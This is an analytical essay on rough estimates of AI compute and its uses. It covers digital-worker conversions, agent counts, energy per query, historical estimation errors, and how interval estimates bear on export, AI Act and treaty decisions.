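The conversion requires a number of tokens that equals a day of human work, which analysts can estimate in several ways. One is to use the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Another is to count the tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person a known time. In METR's measurements on software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person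 an hour, so an eight-hour day would equal 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

Earlier writers compared computers with brains directly. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day.

| One worker's day equals | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens (software tasks, low end) | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens (software tasks, high end) | 2.4 million |
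| 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (brain operations) | about 100,000 |

These results differ by a factor of 800 although they start from the same chips. Other reasonable choices would widen the range. People type about 52 words a minute, and by that standard OpenAI would have about 570 million digital workers.

Epoch AI's estimate of seven million is 70 times the brain-based figure of 100,000, or about 60 times the unrounded figure of 116,000, although Epoch AI writes that the gap is around 500 times. The 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The two methods also count different hours, since the brain calculation uses all 24 hours and the token calculations use an eight-hour working day. Using eight hours for both gives about 350,000 brain-equivalent workers and reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

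The interval from 400,000 to 300 million extends by a factor of about 27 on either side of its geometric midpoint, which is too wide for the usual Fermi standard of being right to within a factor of ten. If we know the number of tokens to within a factor of 3.7, the token count contributes only about 15% of the variance, and the rest comes from converting tokens into workers. An exact token count from OpenAI would therefore reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of about 27 to about 21.

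The conversion is hard because the amount of work done per token varies. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, for which GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On other tasks a model may write thousands of tokens, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) warns that tokens measure a model's activity, not the economic outcome, and that teams of agents may use more tokens because they plan, criticise and retry. The point is correct, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading customers that heavy use is worth paying for.

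The same OpenAI report illustrates the problem. In June 2026, the 10% of companies that used AI most intensively generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as companies in the middle of the range, up from 2.6 times in January. Converting tokens to digital workers at a fixed rate would imply that the heavy users had tripled their lead in digital workers within five months. Some of the increase probably came from additional useful work, and some from agents that use more tokens for the same job, but the token counts don't show how much each contributed.

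Some conclusions could hold even across a range this wide. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI labs at around 10,000, and the bottom of its interval is 40 times that. If models could do everything that AI researchers do, OpenAI would therefore have enough computing capacity for its models to outnumber those researchers many times over. This is a fair argument about capacity, but the estimate contains no evidence about how close models are to being able to do all of that work.

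### Agents that are actually running

The figure of 7 million also describes what OpenAI could run on its chips, most of which were already serving customers. To put millions of digital workers on its own project, OpenAI would have had to take chips away from ChatGPT. A company could use far fewer digital workers for its own work than its chips could run.

Anthropic published a count of its internal AI agents in September 2026. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* instead reports "over 30,000" for the whole company. If the figure covers only one platform, any agents on Anthropic's other platforms would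 add to the total.

According to the same disclosure, Anthropic checks every action its agents take before they carry it out, and it analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. That pace is believable for agents that write some code, run a test and wait for the result, and it suggests that agents counted as "running" spend a fair amount of time waiting.

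Thirty thousand agents would use very little of Anthropic's compute. If they all wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would produce 130 billion tokens a day. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the slower of Corvino's two speeds, this would take about 6,800 H100e. Anthropic had around 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its internal agents would have needed less than 1% of its compute. Even if reading long files made them use ten times as much, they would need only about 6%.

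The disclosure therefore doesn't contradict estimates in the millions. It leaves out everything Anthropic's customers run, which is probably most of the company's inference. It also can't be scaled up to cover other companies, because each may define an agent differently. If one agent starts five helpers to work on parts of a task, a company could report one agent or six.

Agent-hours would be a better unit than agents for comparing companies or months. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock for all of August would add up to about 22 million hours, the same as 133,000 people working full time that month. Agent-hours still don't measure how much the agents achieved. But a developer that already logs every action could report them accurately, so outsiders would not have to guess a writing speed or the number of tokens in a working day.

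## Judging whether an estimate is good enough for a decision

The range for OpenAI's "digital workers" was extremely wide, but even its lower end was high enough to support a conclusion. A much narrower estimate can be useless if the threshold for the decision falls in the middle of its range. Nobody has revealed the true number of digital workers or smuggled chips, so the best evidence on how such estimates go wrong comes from estimates that could later be checked against better numbers. Two well-documented cases are about electricity.

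### Three watt-hours per query

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. Journalists and researchers repeated the figure widely, often adding that it was ten times as much as a Google search. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* redid the calculation:

- A 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10¹⁴ FLOP.
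- An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. At 10% of that speed, a plausible utilisation for inference, the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
- With its share of the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average perhaps 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

The companies then published their own figures. Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in *The Gentle Singularity*. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini app (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). Epoch AI's estimate was within a factor of 1.3 of both, while the 3 Wh figure was 9 to 12 times as high.

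The main mistake was the assumed answer length. De Vries relied on a cost estimate that assumed 2,000 output tokens per query, or about 1,500 words, but answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens. If energy use is proportional to answer length, correcting the length alone reduces the estimate from 3 Wh to about 0.4 Wh. The older estimate also assumed a larger model, less efficient chips and servers running at full power.

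Researchers had measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, which seemed to support the wrong figure. But Epoch AI points out that BLOOM ran on a research cluster that had few users and processed requests one at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many at once.

The 3 Wh figure may also have been more accurate when it was first published. Google reports that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which puts the May 2024 figure at about 8 Wh. Gemini is a different product from ChatGPT, but a change that fast would make almost any estimate misleading within a year.

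The close agreement between the 2025 figures is partly luck, because they don't measure the same thing. Google's 0.24 Wh consists of 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for ordinary processors and memory, and 0.02 Wh each for idle machines and the building. Counting only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres would give 0.10 Wh. Altman didn't explain what his figure covers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

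### Eight percent of America's electricity

In May 1999 Forbes published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills claiming that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data (reproduced in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). In his full report, Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity, or 295 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and predicted that the digital economy would use half of all electricity within a decade.

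In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) replaced Mills's assumptions one by one and got 36 TWh, or about 1%.

| Equipment | Mills, TWh | Corrected, TWh | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, including cooling, instead of 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | five websites per server instead of one, and a fifth of the power |
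| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each instead of 1,000 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | a phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, for 7 hours a week instead of 12 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 0.05 to 0.3 kW each instead of 1 kW |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills's figures were too high in every category, so his errors didn't partly cancel out as errors in a sum should. He seems to have repeatedly taken the most powerful machine, or the maximum power on a machine's label, as typical, although most electronic equipment uses only a third to a half of its rated power. Some of the corrections by Koomey and colleagues are guesses too, such as five websites per server, but they mostly chose values they thought were still too high.

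A check against total electricity use also counted against Mills. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) cites official figures showing that US electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year afterwards, when internet use took off. If the internet had gone from almost nothing in 1995 to 8% of all electricity in 1998, all other electricity use would have had to fall by about 2%. Mills could have replied that many of the PCs and telephone exchanges he counted dated from before 1995, so the check isn't conclusive by itself.

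Mills defended his method before Congress by comparing it to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the number of hot dogs and soft drinks. That is a fair description of a Fermi estimate, and his result was within the usual factor of ten, but the error was still large enough to support the wrong energy policy. Koomey complains that journalists kept citing the 8% figure after it was corrected.

These cases are well known because the estimates failed, so we can't use them to judge how often such estimates fail. By contrast, Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales came within about 7% of the company's own count.

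### Comparing the interval with the threshold

A decision usually changes at some value of the unknown quantity. If that value, the threshold, is well outside the interval, the estimate is good enough even if it is rough. If it is inside, the estimate leaves real doubt. For a lognormal estimate, the chance that the true value is above a threshold *T* is

Φ( ln(median ÷ *T*) ÷ σ )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. For a 90% interval, σ is ln(top ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29.

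Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so σ is 0.52. Suppose one official would hire more export inspectors if smugglers had moved more than 250,000 H100e into China, and another would redesign the export rules if they had moved more than a million. The total has about a 97% chance of being above 250,000 and about a 21% chance of being above a million. The estimate is good enough to decide whether to hire inspectors, but not whether to redesign the rules.

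It is worth repeating the test with a more pessimistic view of the interval, since the published one is probably too narrow.

| How to read the estimate | Above 250,000 H100e | Above 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 97% | 21% |
| As a mixture of the diversion and resale sides | 90% | 24% |
| As if the published interval had only a 50% chance of being right | 78% | 37% |

Hiring inspectors still looks sensible in every row, although the case is clearly weaker in the last one.

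The decision also depends on how much harm each possible error would do. If acting needlessly does harm *A* and failing to act when necessary does harm *B*, acting is better on average when the probability that action is necessary is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). A 21% chance that the rules need redesigning is therefore enough to justify redesigning them if keeping them when they need changing would do about four times as much harm as changing them needlessly. An official who says that the evidence is too weak to act on is also making a judgement about these harms.

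The same reasoning gives a limit on what better information is worth. Suppose that acting needlessly would waste $100 million and failing to act when needed would cost $200 million. Acting is then better if the probability that the total is above the threshold is more than 33%. For a threshold of a million, that probability is 21%, so the official should not act, and the expected loss is 21% of $200 million, or $42 million. A perfect count of smuggled chips would be worth no more than that. With the same costs and the 250,000 threshold, the official should act, and the expected loss is only about $3 million, so more research would hardly be worth paying for.

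No study will produce a perfect count, but one might measure the detection rate, the factor that contributes most to the range. On the diversion side alone, the median is 530,000 H100e. If the detection rate contributes two thirds of the variance, measuring it would change the answer as follows:

| Detection rate | Median total, H100e | Chance of more than 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 530,000 | 17% |
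| 10% | 1.3 million | 75% |
| 25% | 520,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 260,000 | under 1% |

Each possible result would do much to settle the question. By contrast, if investigators resolved every other uncertainty on the diversion side and the values turned out as expected, the chance would only fall from 17% to about 12%.

### Setting export policy

Export officials often have to judge a proposed sale against a total they know only roughly. Suppose they would refuse any sale that increased China's compute by more than 25%. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

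| Proposed sale | Increase if China has 4.8 million H100e | Increase if China has 1.8 million H100e | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 4% | 11% | allow |
| 700,000 H100e | 15% | 39% | unclear |
| 2 million H100e | 42% | 111% | refuse |

The existing estimate is good enough for small and very large sales. For a sale of 700,000 H100e, officials would need either a better estimate or a reason to prefer one kind of error. The answer would also depend on whether the total includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

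### Placing a developer above a legal threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, that helps identify which models count as general-purpose.

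The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate their own training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the true value is always within 30% of the reported one, only reports between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP leave doubt about whether the training compute is above the threshold.

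Outsiders often know a model's training compute only to within a factor of about 3, so they need a central estimate of at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be 95% confident that the model is above the threshold. If 100 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, developers' reports would leave about 13 too close to the threshold to classify, while outside estimates would leave about 48.

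An outside estimate is good enough for deciding which developers to question, because a wrong estimate does little harm there, but it is rarely good enough for imposing a penalty. Deciding what to count is a larger problem than a developer's 30% margin, since including synthetic data and post-training as well as pre-training could multiply a model's total by 2.5.

The guidelines also cover cases where nobody can make a good estimate. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute, it can use fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This fallback seems better than requiring a number that would be mostly guesswork.

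### Accusing a state of breaking an agreement

Proposals for international agreements on AI differ widely on where to limit training compute. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four give compute thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another those above 10²⁵, and two those above 10²⁷. Licensing or monitoring would begin somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the proposal. One H100 running for a year at 30% of its peak speed does about 10²² FLOP.

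The choice of limit determines how large a secret site would have to be to break the agreement:

| Ban on training above | H100s needed to reach it in a year | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 100 | fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,000 | cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100,000 | difficult to conceal, though not impossible |

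If a million H100e were unaccounted for, they could supply around 10,000 sites capable of breaking a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, but only about 10 capable of breaking a 10²⁷ FLOP limit. Searching for the smaller sites would be almost hopeless, because each would have about 100 H100s and need only about 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than that.

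An accusation needs much stronger evidence than a search does. If a false accusation would do nine times as much damage as a missed breach, the accuser should be at least 90% sure that a breach occurred. Neither a residual of untraced chips nor a satellite classifier can make the accuser that sure. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a suspicious site. A rough estimate can justify asking for an inspection, and the inspectors can then look for chips directly.

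### Planning capacity

A power planner has to choose how much capacity to build, so the probability of passing one threshold is less useful. The right amount depends on the relative costs of shortage and surplus. If each missing megawatt costs three times as much as each unused one, the planner should build enough for a 75% chance of meeting demand. That means building 18% above the median estimate if demand is known to within a factor of 1.5, and 57% above if it is known only to within a factor of 3. Uncertainty therefore makes the project more expensive even if the median is correct.

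Energy per query is a poor starting point for this work. ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day in September 2025, at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, would need about 57 megawatts on average. But the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thought OpenAI was using for inference would draw around 400 megawatts. Software that uses OpenAI's models directly, image generation, long reasoning and idle machines could all contribute to the gap. Chips or data-centre capacity are a better starting point for the planner because they account for all of these.

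Another problem with Google's energy figure is that it describes the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but a planner needs the mean, which includes the energy those prompts add.

Growth is the larger uncertainty for any project that takes years to build. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled each year, and that US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If demand grew only 1.7-fold a year, a forecast that assumed doubling would overestimate demand by a factor of 1.8 after three and a half years. Adding capacity in stages would probably help more than counting today's chips more accurately.

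### Rough estimates now or reporting first

People who use these numbers disagree about how much precision policy needs. Mills makes the simplest case for rough estimates with the stadium comparison, arguing that being approximately right is enough. A better version of the argument is that governments have to decide before good data arrive. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The rule was still not in force in April 2026, and at Epoch AI's growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute had grown more than tenfold in the meantime.

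The opposing view is that governments should first require companies to report. Aqib Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's supply estimate, is confident it is right to within an order of magnitude but "would be shocked if it were accurate far beyond that". He argues that without a firm number, judgements about whether export controls work "can only be based on hunches". He wants cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers, and Nvidia to tell the government who uses its chips in foreign-owned clouds in Southeast Asia.

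Zakaria is right that "an order of magnitude", taken literally, isn't enough. A factor of ten either way around 2.8 million H100e gives a range from 280,000, far less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, to 28 million, more than the whole world had in March 2026. No export policy would make sense at both ends. But his actual interval is much narrower, and it is good enough for some decisions, such as those about the smallest and largest sales in the earlier example.

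Each proposed disclosure would replace a particular factor:

| Disclosure | Factor it would replace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies identify their customers | the share of cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent | proposed in January 2024, not in force in April 2026 |
| Nvidia reports who uses its chips in foreign-owned clouds | the guessed size of each overseas cluster, and the allowance for undiscovered ones | Zakaria's proposal, not a rule as of April 2026 |
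| Owners register the location of every AI chip | the residual left after subtracting known owners | in seven of the eight treaty proposals |
| Developers report models above a compute threshold | outside guesses about model size, training data and utilisation of peak speed | required in the EU since August 2025 |

Zakaria also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend US export controls to remote use of restricted chips. It was not yet law when he wrote.

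Cloud reporting would only modestly reduce the uncertainty about China's total compute, because it wouldn't count smuggled chips. If the errors in the parts of Zakaria's estimate are independent, knowing the exact amount of rented compute would narrow the 90% interval from 2.2–4.1 million H100e to about 2.4–3.8 million. If the government also knew the number of smuggled chips, the interval would narrow to about 2.5–3.1 million.

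For a decision about cloud access itself, the reports would make much more difference, since they would cover the unknown quantity directly. Zakaria acknowledges that the reporting rules would have to protect customers' privacy and limit the cloud companies' legal liability. Some customers might use shell companies, so the government would still have to estimate how many the reports had missed.

The two positions are compatible in practice. Officials can act on a rough estimate when the threshold is far outside its range, and demand reports when the threshold is inside or near that range. The estimate also shows which report would be most valuable, as the breakdown of Zakaria's total does.

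### Questions to ask about someone else's estimate

1. What exactly does it count, in which unit, and on what date? How fast has that quantity changed since?
2. Which factor has the widest range, and did anyone measure it?
3. Do most of the assumptions push the result in the same direction? Who would benefit from that?
4. If two estimates agree, do they measure the same thing and use different sources?
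5. Does the result fit a total that someone records for another purpose, such as electricity sales or company revenue?
6. At what value would your decision change, and is that value outside the 90% interval?
7. Would you decide the same way if the interval had only a 50% chance of being right?
8. Which error would cost you more, and could you take a cheaper step first, such as asking the company or inspecting the site?
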